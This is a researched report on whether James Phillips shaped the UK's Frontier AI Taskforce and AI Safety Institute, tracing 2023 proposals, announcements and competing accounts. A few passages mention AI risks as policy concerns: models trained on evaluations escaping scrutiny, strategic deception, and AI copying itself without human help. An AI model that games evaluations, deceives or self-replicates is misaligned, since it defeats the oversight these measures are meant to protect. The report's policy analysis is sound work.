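# James W. Phillips's influence on the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute

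## Who is James Phillips, and what did the government set up?

James W. Phillips is a neuroscientist who advised the British prime minister Boris Johnson on science and technology from April 2020 to September 2022. In 2023, he argued that the British state needed its own experts in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Rishi Sunak's government built something close to that the same year. It put £100 million into a taskforce on the newest AI systems, hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, and turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, whose staff test how dangerous the most capable AI models could be.

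The similarity between what Phillips wanted and what Sunak built does not show how much Phillips influenced it. Phillips had been a special adviser, a political appointee who advises a minister, rather than a permanent civil servant. He left about six months before the government first announced the taskforce in March 2023, and he held no government post when ministers took any of the decisions examined here. Others who worried about AI, including Henry de Zoete, worked in Downing Street. Phillips had no right to see advice or attend meetings, so any influence he had must have come through his publications, his contacts, or what he had left behind in Whitehall.

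### A neuroscientist in No 10

Phillips earned his doctorate in neuroscience at Cambridge and worked at Janelia, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's research campus near Washington. The British Neuroscience Association gave him its prize for graduate thesis of the year, according to *Invert the order*, the notice for his seminar at the Research on Research Institute. He was also interested in metascience, the study of how to organise and fund scientists so that they get better results. In 2018 he and several others wrote an article in the Telegraph calling for a British version of ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the precursor of the internet.

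The second interest took him into government. In January 2020 Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, published a blog post inviting "weirdos and misfits" to come and work in Downing Street. Phillips recalled in a Statecraft interview, *How to Build the British ARPA*, that he already knew Cummings slightly through a circle of people who studied ARPA and Bell Labs. He started on 15 April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown and a few months after finishing his doctorate. He worked both in the No 10 Policy Unit, where a handful of advisers each cover a subject for the prime minister, and as special adviser on science and technology to the secretary of state. He thinks he was the Policy Unit's first lead on science and technology.

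Covid took up much of his first year. Before he arrived, a No 10 colleague, Ben Warner, asked him to phone around to find out what the government was missing, and he spent about ten days doing so from his parents' garden. The calls led him to rapid mass testing, among other things. British rules then allowed only tests as sensitive as PCR, the laboratory method, which officials credited with catching 99 per cent of infections. The scientists Phillips found thought that speed and scale mattered as much as sensitivity. A test that misses half of all infections, used on the whole population, will still find far more cases than a near-perfect test used on a few people.

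According to RoRI, Phillips was on the team that published the first modelling of this idea, in April 2020. He then spent about three months failing to persuade anyone. He told Statecraft that this changed in July, after Cummings asked him to write the argument down. Phillips wrote 20 pages in a Sunday afternoon, setting out what a critic would have to refute, and Cummings put the case to a meeting that included Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. Everyone there more or less agreed. Phillips was less pleased that rapid testing then went to the bureaucracy that already ran PCR testing, where people who had resisted the idea took charge of it. He concluded that a government must hire a purpose-built team if it wants to act outside the consensus.

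This is Phillips's own account and it reflects well on him, though he readily credits others. He says the effort made real progress only after John Bell, an Oxford professor of medicine, took up the cause. The episode is relevant because Sunak's government also set up a purpose-built team of outside experts, for AI, three years later.

Phillips had come to work on the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has £800 million to fund ambitious science quickly and with as few administrative hurdles as possible, according to Physics World's *UK creates ‘high-risk, high reward’ research funding agency*. He helped design it in twice-weekly meetings in the Cabinet Room with Cummings, Vallance, the head of the main public research funder and a few officials. Cummings left Downing Street in November 2020. Phillips stayed until September 2022, according to Research Professional News' *James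 Phillips says funding agency must be protected from Treasury ‘meddling’*. He later held an honorary fellowship at University College London and wrote a newsletter.

Phillips's team in No 10 had been discussing AI well before he left. In *Mind games*, an article for the Spectator, Phillips (2023) wrote that the team often talked to researchers at AI companies and grew steadily more worried. He said the researchers believed they were closer to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, than anyone was saying in public, and that some were frightened by systems they could not predict or control.

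In 2021, a year before the launch of ChatGPT, Phillips also warned a group of MPs that AI models could carry somebody else's politics. One response was "What's AI?" The anecdote comes from *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation for which Phillips gave an interview. Dunn mentions no result of the meeting. The anecdote is decent evidence that Phillips took AI seriously early, but weaker evidence of a connection between his 2021 warning and the decisions of 2023, because he warned the MPs about political bias in the models, while the government's later testing programme also covered the loss of human control.

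Phillips told Dunn that he had expected to find "deep competence" behind the circus of politics, but had instead found the experts outnumbered and technical knowledge often missing altogether. He carried that complaint into his writing of 2023. "Securing Liberal Democratic Control of AGI through UK Leadership" (the AGI paper) appeared in his newsletter. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do any intellectual task that a human can. He was then a lead author of Blair and Hague's *A New National Purpose* (the Blair-Hague AI report), according to the biographical note under his Spectator article.

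### The Taskforce and the Institute

The body the government set up has had four names. The government announced it as the Foundation Model Taskforce in the spring of 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. A foundation model is an AI system trained on a very large amount of data and usable for many different tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. This report uses "the Taskforce" for the body under its first two names and "the Institute" for the body under its last two.

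| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March 2023 | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models in its *Integrated Review Refresh* |
| 24 April 2023 | Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, give the Taskforce an initial £100 million |
| 18 June 2023 | The government names Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair |
| September 2023 | The Foundation Model Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
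| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and AI companies meet at the Bletchley Park summit |
| 2 November 2023 | The Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still in the chair |
| February 2025 | The Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 24 July 2026 | Andy Burnham's government announces that responsibility for the Institute will move to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |

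The date of the first announcement matters most for any claim that Phillips started this work. The UK government announced the Taskforce in March 2023, in its *Integrated Review Refresh 2023*, a paper on security and foreign policy. RUSI's *How Refreshing?*, an assessment from a defence think tank, dates that paper to 13 March. The CBI, the employers' federation, also highlighted a planned taskforce on AI foundation models in its notes on the Refresh. Histories often begin with the £100 million announced in April, but the government's announcement of that money, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, describes the Taskforce as already announced the month before.

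Ministers had received similar official advice even before any of Phillips's 2023 publications. In a December 2022 memo, the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government, urged them to build national capability in foundation models quickly. The council's *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023) refers back to that memo.

Ministers' aims for the Taskforce shifted during the spring. In April the UK government talked mostly about growth and public services. The Taskforce would build "sovereign" capability, spread the use of foundation models through the economy, and start its first pilots in public services within six months. Donelan also called the safety and reliability of such systems the greatest capability Britain could develop, but her reason was that the public and businesses would then trust AI enough to adopt it. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, was to advise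 on the Taskforce's development until it had its own chair.

By 18 June ministers had moved safety research to first place among the Taskforce's priorities, as preparation for a global summit in the autumn, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. It also said that AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

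Both announcements cited the Vaccine Taskforce, which had procured Covid vaccines outside normal government procedures, as the model. In June, ministers said they wanted to copy its "agility and delegated authority" so that the chair could make decisions quickly. If anyone outside government redirected the AI Taskforce towards safety, they probably did so in the eight weeks between the two announcements.

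The government's language about AI became more alarming in the autumn. On 26 October Sunak spoke at the Royal Society about the possibility of humanity "losing control of AI completely", as Heale (2023) reported for the Spectator in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*. A week later, on the second day of the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* included the same phrase in a list of risks that the Institute would study. The Institute's staff would test new frontier models before and after release, starting with those expected in 2024.

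The £100 million was for the Taskforce, and ministers had always called it initial funding. The Institute's funding is less clear, because ministers announced no budget for it in November. They announced only Sunak's commitment to invest in safe AI for the rest of the decade and the Institute's priority access to a £300 million network of research computers.

In July 2026, Burnham's government launched a body called the AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord (Patrick) Vallance, who had attended the rapid-testing meeting. It is a new body, not a revival of the 2023 Taskforce. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, it directs national AI strategy and gets the public sector using AI, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, runs it from day to day. The Institute continues alongside it, but needed a new place in government because Burnham had disbanded the science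 and technology department, as Computer Weekly's *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* reported. The two taskforces are easy to confuse, especially in older texts, because the 2023 body was sometimes called the "AI Taskforce" too. Phillips used that name for Hogarth's Taskforce in October 2023.

### Three kinds of influence

Someone can influence a decision in at least three ways. They may originate it, so that without them nobody in power would have taken it up at that time. They may change its design after others have decided to act. Or they may build support for it among the people who need to agree to it, fund it or not block it. In practice, a person can do one of these without the others. ARIA is a good example, because Phillips has described his own part in it in some detail.

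Phillips does not claim to have originated ARIA. He told Statecraft that a British ARPA "wasn't really our idea", since people had been suggesting one for decades. His 2018 Telegraph article was one of many calls for such an agency. Cummings made it government policy, after setting it in 2019 as one of four conditions for going to work for Johnson.

The work Phillips describes doing himself was mostly design. He and his colleagues went through the legal arrangements of other agencies, deciding which rules to drop and which to add. They left ARIA's business case practically empty so that the agency's leaders would choose the programmes and its board, not Whitehall, would manage the money. They also added a clause that lets a minister close the agency without new legislation after ten years.

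Winning support was a separate task, and the best tool for it was the 2019 Conservative manifesto's promise of a "high-risk, high-reward" agency. Whenever an official objected that the plan was risky, Phillips and his allies could answer that the country had voted for a high-risk agency.

The idea of rapid testing came from scientists Phillips had reached by phone. The 20 pages he wrote helped win the argument for it, but he did not get the design he wanted.

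To have originated the Taskforce, Phillips would need to have told ministers something before 13 March 2023 that they were not already hearing from others, which is hard to show given the AI Council's memo. Evidence that he influenced its design would be an unusual feature that appeared first in his writing and later in the government's plans. The fact that both favoured the Vaccine Taskforce as a model proves little, because it was the obvious precedent for ministers who wanted to act quickly, and Burnham's government turned to it again in 2026. Support is the hardest kind of influence to document because it happens in conversations, and the evidence is mostly what the participants later chose to say.

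## What did Phillips propose in 2023, and what did the government adopt?

### The AGI paper and the Guardian interview

Phillips made his 2023 proposals in the AGI paper, an interview with the Guardian that spring, and the Blair-Hague AI report of 13 June. The June report is by far the most detailed, so most of the comparison with government policy has to rely on it.

The evidence about the AGI paper is second-hand. The paper's title gives its general aim, that Britain should take a lead so that liberal democracies control AGI. Phillips also published replies to comments on the paper. The most useful other evidence is a footnote in which Blair and Hague cite it. This is not enough to compare the paper's proposals with what ministers did, but it helps to date the paper.

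The footnote is attached to a complaint about computing power. The government's Future of Compute review, finished in March 2023, had proposed a very large supercomputer for 2026. Blair and Hague objected that the whole British state would then have only about as much computing power as OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4 in 2022, and would have to share it among many uses. The footnote's position suggests that the AGI paper discussed the review. If it did, Phillips published the paper between March and 13 June. In that case, it could have come before the Taskforce was first announced on 13 March only if he published it in the first days of that month, and the footnote doesn't show whether he did.

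The exact day doesn't matter much to the question of who originated the Taskforce. According to RUSI, Liz Truss, then prime minister, launched the Integrated Review Refresh in September 2022, so officials had about six months to write it. A newsletter post in early March would have come very late to add a new body to it. If Phillips influenced that first announcement, he probably did so privately, before he published anything.

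In the Guardian, Phillips called for a government AI research arm staffed by people who had built the technology. The government's first plans for the Taskforce were different. In March, the technology news site Tech Monitor wrote that ministers wanted experts from industry and academia to report on how foundation models could help the economy and society. Later that month, the technology secretary's *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* (Donelan, 2023) described a team from government and industry that would "define and deliver the right interventions and investment". The plan had changed by 7 September, when the science department (DSIT) published its progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). The report has sections on recruiting expert AI researchers and on building the technical foundations for AI research inside government.

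Ministers had gone from asking experts for advice about AI to hiring experts to study it. Of all the changes to the Taskforce that year, this one most resembles something Phillips had asked for, but he was not the only person asking. In *Snippets 10*, a newsletter post from about 20–22 March, Cummings complained that Whitehall had very little top technical talent and that almost all the best people in AI worked for companies.

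### Advice for a Taskforce that already existed

Blair and Hague's report lists four authors (Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth) and seven contributors. The report endorsed the Taskforce, which ministers had announced three months earlier, and made many recommendations for running it.

Ministers used the Vaccine Taskforce as a simple model of speed. Phillips and his co-authors agreed about the need for speed but thought an AI taskforce's job would differ in important ways. The Vaccine Taskforce knew from the start that it had to buy vaccines as soon as possible, whereas nobody yet knew what an AI taskforce could most usefully do. An AI taskforce would also need to work with many more departments than the Vaccine Taskforce, which dealt mostly with companies and laboratories outside government.

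They therefore wanted the Taskforce to begin with an exploratory phase. They feared that if ministers fixed the mission too early, it would rest on the assumptions of spring 2023. During this phase, staff would look for valuable opportunities and could already invest in some. Staff would then take a few areas to the prime minister for approval and pursue those in the Vaccine Taskforce's more single-minded way, while keeping some money back for further exploration.

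The authors therefore argued against normal Treasury processes. To get money from the Treasury, officials usually write a business case that sets out what a project will deliver, which a researcher often cannot know in advance. Phillips had dealt with the same problem at ARIA, so he may well have influenced this passage. The authors wanted the government to protect the Taskforce from such processes, by legislation if necessary, and to let its leader build a new team instead of inheriting existing units. They also proposed "tours of duty", in which technical experts and executives from AI companies would spend a year in government.

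| Recommendation, 13 June 2023 | Government policy before that date | Position at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The head reports directly to the prime minister | Reports to the prime minister and the technology secretary | The chair's line to both kept on Hogarth's appointment |
| An exploratory phase comes before a fixed mission | First pilots in public services due within six months | Safety research first from June, with no exploratory phase announced |
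| Freedom from Treasury processes, by legislation if necessary | The Vaccine Taskforce as the model | A promise of "delegated authority", but no legislation |
| More than £100 million | £100 million as initial funding | A promise to keep investing until the end of the decade, but no new total |
| Two aims: safe AI and public deployment | Both aims, with more emphasis on growth and public services | Safety work in the Institute, deployment work in the science department |

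Counting the matches between the proposals and what the government adopted would give Phillips and his co-authors too much credit. For example, Hogarth got a direct line to Sunak, but Tech Monitor had reported that arrangement in March, and the UK government repeated it in April. Phillips and his co-authors were either asking ministers to stick to that plan, or they wanted the Taskforce to answer only to the prime minister, which did not happen.

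The four authors wanted the Taskforce to keep both of its aims, safety and public deployment. They saw it as the first step towards AI infrastructure for the whole state, beginning with fairly mundane jobs such as allocating casework and drafting documents. In November, ministers separated the two aims and gave the Institute only the safety work, which left them further from the recommendation than they had been at the start of the year.

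The proposal for an exploratory phase seems to have had no effect either. The first priority that Tech Monitor reported in March was for the Taskforce to present a clear mission, which is close to the opposite of exploring. The Taskforce's purpose changed a good deal during 2023, which could be called exploration, but ministers had put safety research first by 18 June, before Hogarth's team had time to explore anything.

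Blair and Hague's report also called for far more computing power. The Future of Compute review had proposed a national research resource with 3,000 AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run models. Blair and Hague wanted 30,000, and wanted the government to have its large supercomputer within a year instead of by 2026. Cummings had suggested in March that No 10 buy about 100,000. By November ministers had not adopted the 30,000-chip target.

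### Sentinel and the Institute

The Taskforce recommendations were mostly comments on a body ministers had already set up. Sentinel was the placeholder name for a proposed new national laboratory that would test and control advanced AI, and that foreign partners could join.

The authors thought that the leading companies had mostly behaved responsibly so far, but gave reasons not to rely on this. Competition gives companies an incentive to put other things before safety, and a company that controlled very advanced AI might become more powerful than the state. The government also could not regulate systems that its own staff did not understand. Blair and Hague gave Sentinel three objectives:

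- Its staff would develop ways to examine advanced AI systems for safety, and to control and contain them. They would design evaluations and keep some of them secret, because developers could otherwise train a model on the tests and it might then escape scrutiny.
- They would keep Britain and its partners close to the frontier in their understanding of AI, without pushing the frontier forward. For example, they might judge whether superintelligence was likely within two years, and help to coordinate a slowdown.
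- They would support a wider range of research, especially on algorithms that people can interpret and control. The authors worried that companies were putting too much of their effort into large language models.

The Institute most closely resembles the first of these objectives. In a letter to the chair of a House of Lords committee on 2 November, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), the technology secretary wrote that the Institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and that it would concentrate on the most advanced systems. Some of her reasons also appeared in the June report. She wrote that companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and that governments needed to understand the technology better before they could make good policy on it. She also cited national security, writing that only governments can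 run some evaluations because they require very sensitive knowledge.

Donelan's letter also covers part of the second objective, since the Institute's researchers were to inform British and international policymaking. She did not mention coordinating a slowdown or funding alternatives to large language models.

The clearest difference seems to be regulation. Donelan wrote that the Institute was "not a regulator itself" and would not determine government regulation, whereas the June authors wanted Sentinel to become the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Sentinel would not have started as a regulator either. Its researchers would have advised on rules, and the government would have set up a British regulator alongside it in the medium term. The authors argued that nobody could yet predict what a new model would be able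 to do, so a regulator would need continuing research to know which rules to write. Donelan accepted a weaker version of this when she said that the Institute would supply technical tools for governance and regulation.

Ministers adopted none of the measures that research was supposed to lead to. They did not create an AI regulator in 2023, or plan for the Institute to take on international regulation within five years, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. Phillips and his co-authors had suggested that companies might at first pledge to hand over their code and other model details, and that governments might later make this a legal duty. At the end of 2023, the Institute still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

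Blair and Hague also listed four "red lines" for Sentinel, conditions without which they expected it to fail. The red lines are a stricter test of the Institute than the objectives are.

Phillips and his co-authors wrote that it would be better not to fund Sentinel at all than to fund it too poorly to matter globally. They pointed out that DeepMind had spent about £1 billion a year before its merger with Google's other AI laboratory. The Taskforce's £100 million was far less, though the comparison is a bit unfair because DeepMind trains large models and the Institute mainly tests other people's, which costs less.

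Another condition was freedom of action like ARIA's, which comes from an act of Parliament. The Institute had no such act. The proposal also called for a technical expert in charge, such as the leader of a frontier AI laboratory. Hogarth knew the field well but came to the job as an investor. The last condition was strong information security, both to stop dangerous models from leaking and to contain them. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the Institute met this condition, because governments publish little about how they protect such work. Ministers had therefore crossed at least one of the proposal's red lines, and perhaps three.

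The government also ignored a proposal to wind down the AI functions of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and spend the money on Sentinel. The Turing would have concentrated on "digital twins", computer models of real objects or systems. Phillips and his co-authors argued that the Turing had not kept Britain at the cutting edge, and that a shortage of money could not fully explain this, because the Canadian institute Mila and the open-source group EleutherAI had done well on low budgets.

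Ministers treated the Turing as a partner instead. When the UK government announced the £100 million in April, it quoted only two people from outside government, and one was Doug Gurr, the Turing's chair. The idea was not new. Blair and Hague cite an earlier article on the Turing's failure, and Cummings had written in March that serious people in AI thought the institute was damaging the field in Britain.

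### Did the authors propose the summit?

The chapter on international regulation does not propose a summit. The closest it comes is a call for world leaders to sign a statement on the potential and dangers of AI, modelled on the Russell-Einstein manifesto of 1955, in which prominent scientists warned about nuclear weapons. The chapter recommends that the government approach every country, including China, whatever its diplomatic relations with Britain, and begin with loose, unenforced principles. Its reasoning is that no government wants AI that creates serious risks it cannot control, and that the Chinese Communist Party also wants controllable AI, though sometimes for very different reasons.

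The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 fits that description quite well. Britain, the United States, China and others signed it, and it has no legal force. But Sunak had announced the summit on 7 June, six days before the report came out, and Blair and Hague acknowledge in the report that the prime minister had already begun the international conversation. Whether to include China was still undecided that summer, so the report could have strengthened the case for doing so, but the timing doesn't show that it did.

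The more demanding international proposals from Phillips and his co-authors made little progress in 2023, and the Bletchley summit produced none of them. They wanted a new United Nations framework or treaty limited to the most urgent dangers, and an agreement among all nuclear powers to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They also wanted governments to discuss outright bans on some capabilities, including strategic deception and AI that can copy itself without human help.

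### What the dates can and cannot show

On 12 June, Sunak announced in a speech that leading AI companies would give Britain access to their models. The June report came out the next day, and on 18 June the government named Hogarth as chair.

The report's publication cannot have caused the agreement on model access, which Sunak had already announced. It is also very unlikely to have caused Hogarth's appointment, which came only five days later. In April the UK government had said that it was already looking for a chair and would announce its choice in the summer.

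The turn towards safety also began before the report. Hayward (2023) wrote in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* that the government had started to brief journalists about a tougher approach in the months after its March white paper, as some scientists issued apocalyptic warnings and people panicked about ChatGPT. In his speech on 12 June, Sunak said he wanted to develop "safe AI".

If the published report changed any decision, it was most likely the decision to create the Institute. Ministers announced the Institute more than four months after the report, and the April announcement had not included a permanent laboratory for testing models. The timing is therefore compatible with influence, and the Institute is a reasonably close match for Sentinel. But the government already had a safety taskforce, promises of access to models and a summit to prepare for, so it might well have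 made the taskforce permanent without any such report.

Publication dates are also a poor guide to when people in government first heard an idea. The report's team said in *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, a post written for the launch, that they had started thinking about a paper on AI as soon as they published their first joint report in February. The government had not yet announced the Taskforce. The team, or Phillips by himself, could have shown drafts to officials or talked to them at any point in the spring.

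Cummings wrote in March that people had been briefing Whitehall, including No 10, about AI for months, though he did not name them. He thought Sunak's only way round the bureaucracy, and a partial one, was to copy what the government did with vaccines in 2020 and appoint someone who reported to the prime minister. He thought No 10 was unlikely to do anything useful. Cummings had been Phillips's boss, and their ideas about Whitehall overlapped so much that it is hard to say whose advice a minister would have been following.

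The wider circle was also small. Marc Warner, head of the AI company Faculty, was the other outsider the government quoted in April. Blair and Hague thank him in their acknowledgements, along with Nathan Benaich, who wrote the State of AI report with Hogarth. Cummings had recommended Hogarth's and Warner's Twitter accounts to his readers in March. These connections mean that Phillips's arguments could have reached ministers without leaving a public record, but they aren't evidence that he persuaded anybody. Ministers could just as easily have heard the same arguments from someone else.

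It is also hard to tell how much of the report was Phillips's work, because he was one of four authors. A few passages look like his. The report twice cites his newsletter, repeatedly holds up ARIA as a model, and praises Janelia, where he had worked. Nothing comparable connects him in particular with Sentinel, the part that matters most here. The names of a former Labour prime minister and a former Conservative leader on the cover may also have drawn ministers' attention.

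## Whom do participants and commentators credit?

In published accounts of why Sunak acted, participants and commentators credit Henry de Zoete, Matt Clifford, the heads of three AI companies, and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton. None of them credits Phillips with a specific decision. The accounts contradict each other in places, and some come from Sunak and Clifford, who now work for or advise AI companies.

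### Three chief executives in the Cabinet Room

Sunak's own explanation begins with a meeting with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) dates to 24 May. In 2026 he told Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about it in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Smith's podcast Tools and Weapons. He said the three men came to tell him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected, and that political leaders needed to prepare for the risks. He thought about it overnight and told his team the next morning that they had to do something. He wanted the summit to include companies because they, rather than governments, were developing the technology. Some people in government doubted that they could organise a summit in six months.

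The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) goes further and traces the Institute to this meeting. The meeting can't fully explain the Institute's origins, because ministers had already announced the Taskforce in March. It much more plausibly influenced the decisions of June, since Sunak announced the summit two weeks after the meeting and ministers then prioritised safety research.

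Billy Perrigo, who spoke to two people with knowledge of the meeting, described it differently in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The conversation began politely, with the opportunities for the British economy, and then Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning for November.

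The two versions disagree about who raised the risks and whether the summit was Sunak's response to the meeting. The chief executives may have given Sunak the idea on 24 May, in which case nobody else needed to suggest it. But if he arrived already worried and with a summit in mind, somebody had probably persuaded him earlier. The candidates include his advisers, scientists and outside writers like Phillips.

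Neither version is fully reliable. The best-known declaration of the kind Perrigo describes, a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, only became public on 30 May. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, or Perrigo's sources may have merged two conversations. Sunak also has an interest in the story. He is a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, a post covered in a September 2025 letter from the committee that vets former ministers' jobs (ACOBA, *Business Appointment Application*, 2025), and he also advises Microsoft. His version makes the companies look responsible, because their leaders volunteer a warning, and it presents the summit as his own idea.

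### Warnings before the May meeting

Dunn gives de Zoete, who arrived in Downing Street in 2022, the largest role. De Zoete told Simon Case, then the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently visited the White House to warn that they did not fully understand what their models were doing or how dangerous they might be. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing fake voice recording made with AI.

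If Dunn has the date right, Altman gave Sunak a demonstration of AI some time before the three chief executives came to Downing Street. That supports Perrigo's version, in which Sunak already wanted to discuss the risks. It also makes de Zoete more likely than Phillips to have changed Sunak's mind, because de Zoete worked in Downing Street and could arrange meetings.

De Zoete also knew Altman. Dunn writes that they had worked together in Silicon Valley, and de Zoete's Oxford Martin School biography, *Henry de Zoete*, mentions a start-up backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm that Altman used to run. The biography also credits de Zoete with leading Britain's approach to AI, including the Bletchley summit and the creation of the Institute. People usually write or approve their own biographies for such pages, so it is good evidence of his job but weaker evidence of how much of the result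 was due to him. Dunn relies mostly on interviews with people who asked not to be named, so it is difficult to tell who is crediting de Zoete.

Dunn reports that Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, also spoke to the government early. Shortly after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Hinton met Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, and told him that superintelligence carried huge risks. According to someone who was there, Hinton was especially worried about persuasion. He said Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol just by tweeting, and asked what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do. Phillips had given MPs a fairly similar warning in 2021 about models with somebody else's politics, but Hinton reached a minister, at a time when ministers had a reason to listen. Dunn doesn't connect the conversation with any particular decision.

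Other accounts put more weight on events than on advisers. In 2023 the Guardian listed ChatGPT, Hinton's public warnings and the G7 among the reasons for the government's change of direction. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper on British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI, likewise presents the summit and the Institute as responses to the concern that followed ChatGPT. These events surely contributed, but every rich country had ChatGPT in 2023 and most didn't hire a team of researchers to test the models, so the British response also needs a more local explanation.

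### Who designed the Taskforce?

Clifford has the clearest claim to the Taskforce's design, partly because he claims it on his own website, where he writes that he "led the design work" and then led the preparations and negotiations for the summit. Harry Booth, in TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024), wrote more modestly that Clifford "helped design" the Taskforce in the spring of 2023. The official announcements are consistent with both descriptions, since Clifford was advising on the Taskforce's development before it had a chair. That autumn the UK government also named him vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, and said the appointment showed how closely the Taskforce and the summit were working together.

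Clifford's role was public at the time, so two possible sources of bias give little reason to doubt that he did a large share of the work. He now leads international affairs at Anthropic, where a reputation for having built the Institute is useful to him. Booth was writing for a list of the hundred most influential people in AI, a format that encourages writers to credit individuals.

Hogarth's influence probably began before he had a job in government. In April 2023, a month after ministers announced the Taskforce, he published an essay in the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, saying that companies were racing towards AGI with too little oversight. Ministers knew from the essay what sort of chair he would be when they appointed him about two months later, so in choosing him they also chose to take the extreme risks seriously.

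The New York Times describes Hogarth as a co-founder of the Institute. He had more to lose financially than most of the others, as he was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after taking the job. He called the choice "expensive". According to the newspaper, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion.

Hogarth gave evidence on 12 September 2023 as the Taskforce's chair, in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). Clifford gave evidence on 8 November as the prime minister's representative for the summit, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Their titles confirm who was responsible for what, but not where they got their ideas.

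Perrigo's TIME article doesn't credit anyone with at least one important choice, the request for the companies' model weights. It reports that, after the companies promised access to their models in June, a small team in Downing Street was still working out what this meant. The government asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have let it run and inspect the models directly. The companies refused and the government dropped the request. The Blair-Hague AI report had suggested something similar that month, so it could have influenced the request, but any team that wanted to test a model thoroughly might have asked for its weights.

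The Citizens, a campaigning journalism group critical of the Taskforce, blamed large technology companies and effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. Its *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) listed the links of four people: Clifford and the researchers Paul Christiano, Yoshua Bengio and David Krueger. These included Hassabis's investment in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, and Christiano's former job at OpenAI. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) brought the findings to a wider audience just before the summit.

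The Citizens' evidence shows who knew whom more clearly than who decided what. Most of the four joined the Taskforce after ministers had set it up, so their connections can't explain why it existed, though they could help explain what it worked on. The Citizens wanted to discredit the Taskforce's focus on distant catastrophes instead of present harms such as bias and disinformation, so its choice of facts calls for some caution.

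### What people have said about Phillips

Phillips appears in some of these accounts, but never as the source of a decision. Dunn interviewed him and quotes him on the shortage of technical knowledge in government, then turns to de Zoete for the events of 2022 and 2023. The Citizens looked for connections to Cummings and found one in Clifford, who chaired the agency that Cummings had wanted. They do not mention Phillips, who had worked for Cummings, but they were investigating the Taskforce's members, and he wasn't one.

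Cummings knew both Phillips and de Zoete well, so his account would be useful, but in his March 2023 newsletter he did not name the people briefing Whitehall about AI.

Phillips's colleagues at Blair's institute wrote about Sentinel in *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, to promote a proposal. They asked readers for comments and, having only just finished the report, did not claim to have influenced anyone. One reader replied that they hoped the government would take the report seriously.

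Phillips comes closest to linking himself with the Bletchley summit in his Spectator article of October 2023. He describes the frightened researchers his No 10 team used to talk to, and then writes "This is why" the Taskforce was hosting a summit. This reads most naturally as saying that the danger itself was the reason, and that Phillips had heard about it early, although a quick reader could take it to mean that his team's conversations led to the summit.

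He said even less in his 2024 Statecraft interview, where he talked at length about rapid testing and ARIA, including his part in each, but did not mention the AI Taskforce. The omission isn't very surprising, because the interview was mainly about his time in government, which ended before the Taskforce began. Still, he was discussing how to build new institutions quickly with outside experts, and the Taskforce would have been an obvious example if he thought of it as partly his.

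### Private channels

Phillips had several ways of reaching the people who made these decisions, including through Cummings's circle. According to Dunn, de Zoete was an old colleague of Cummings from the education department and Vote Leave, the Brexit campaign. De Zoete also sat on the Cabinet Office's board from 2020 to 2024, so he and Phillips were around Downing Street in the same years and could easily have discussed AI. Dunn writes about both men in the same article but doesn't describe any contact between them.

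Vallance is another possibility. Phillips told Statecraft that Vallance had been "incredibly helpful" in setting up ARIA and sat on the panels that interviewed its future leaders. Vallance remained the government's chief scientific adviser until the spring of 2023, so he was still in the post when ministers announced the Taskforce. The argument over rapid testing had already given him reason to respect Phillips's judgement.

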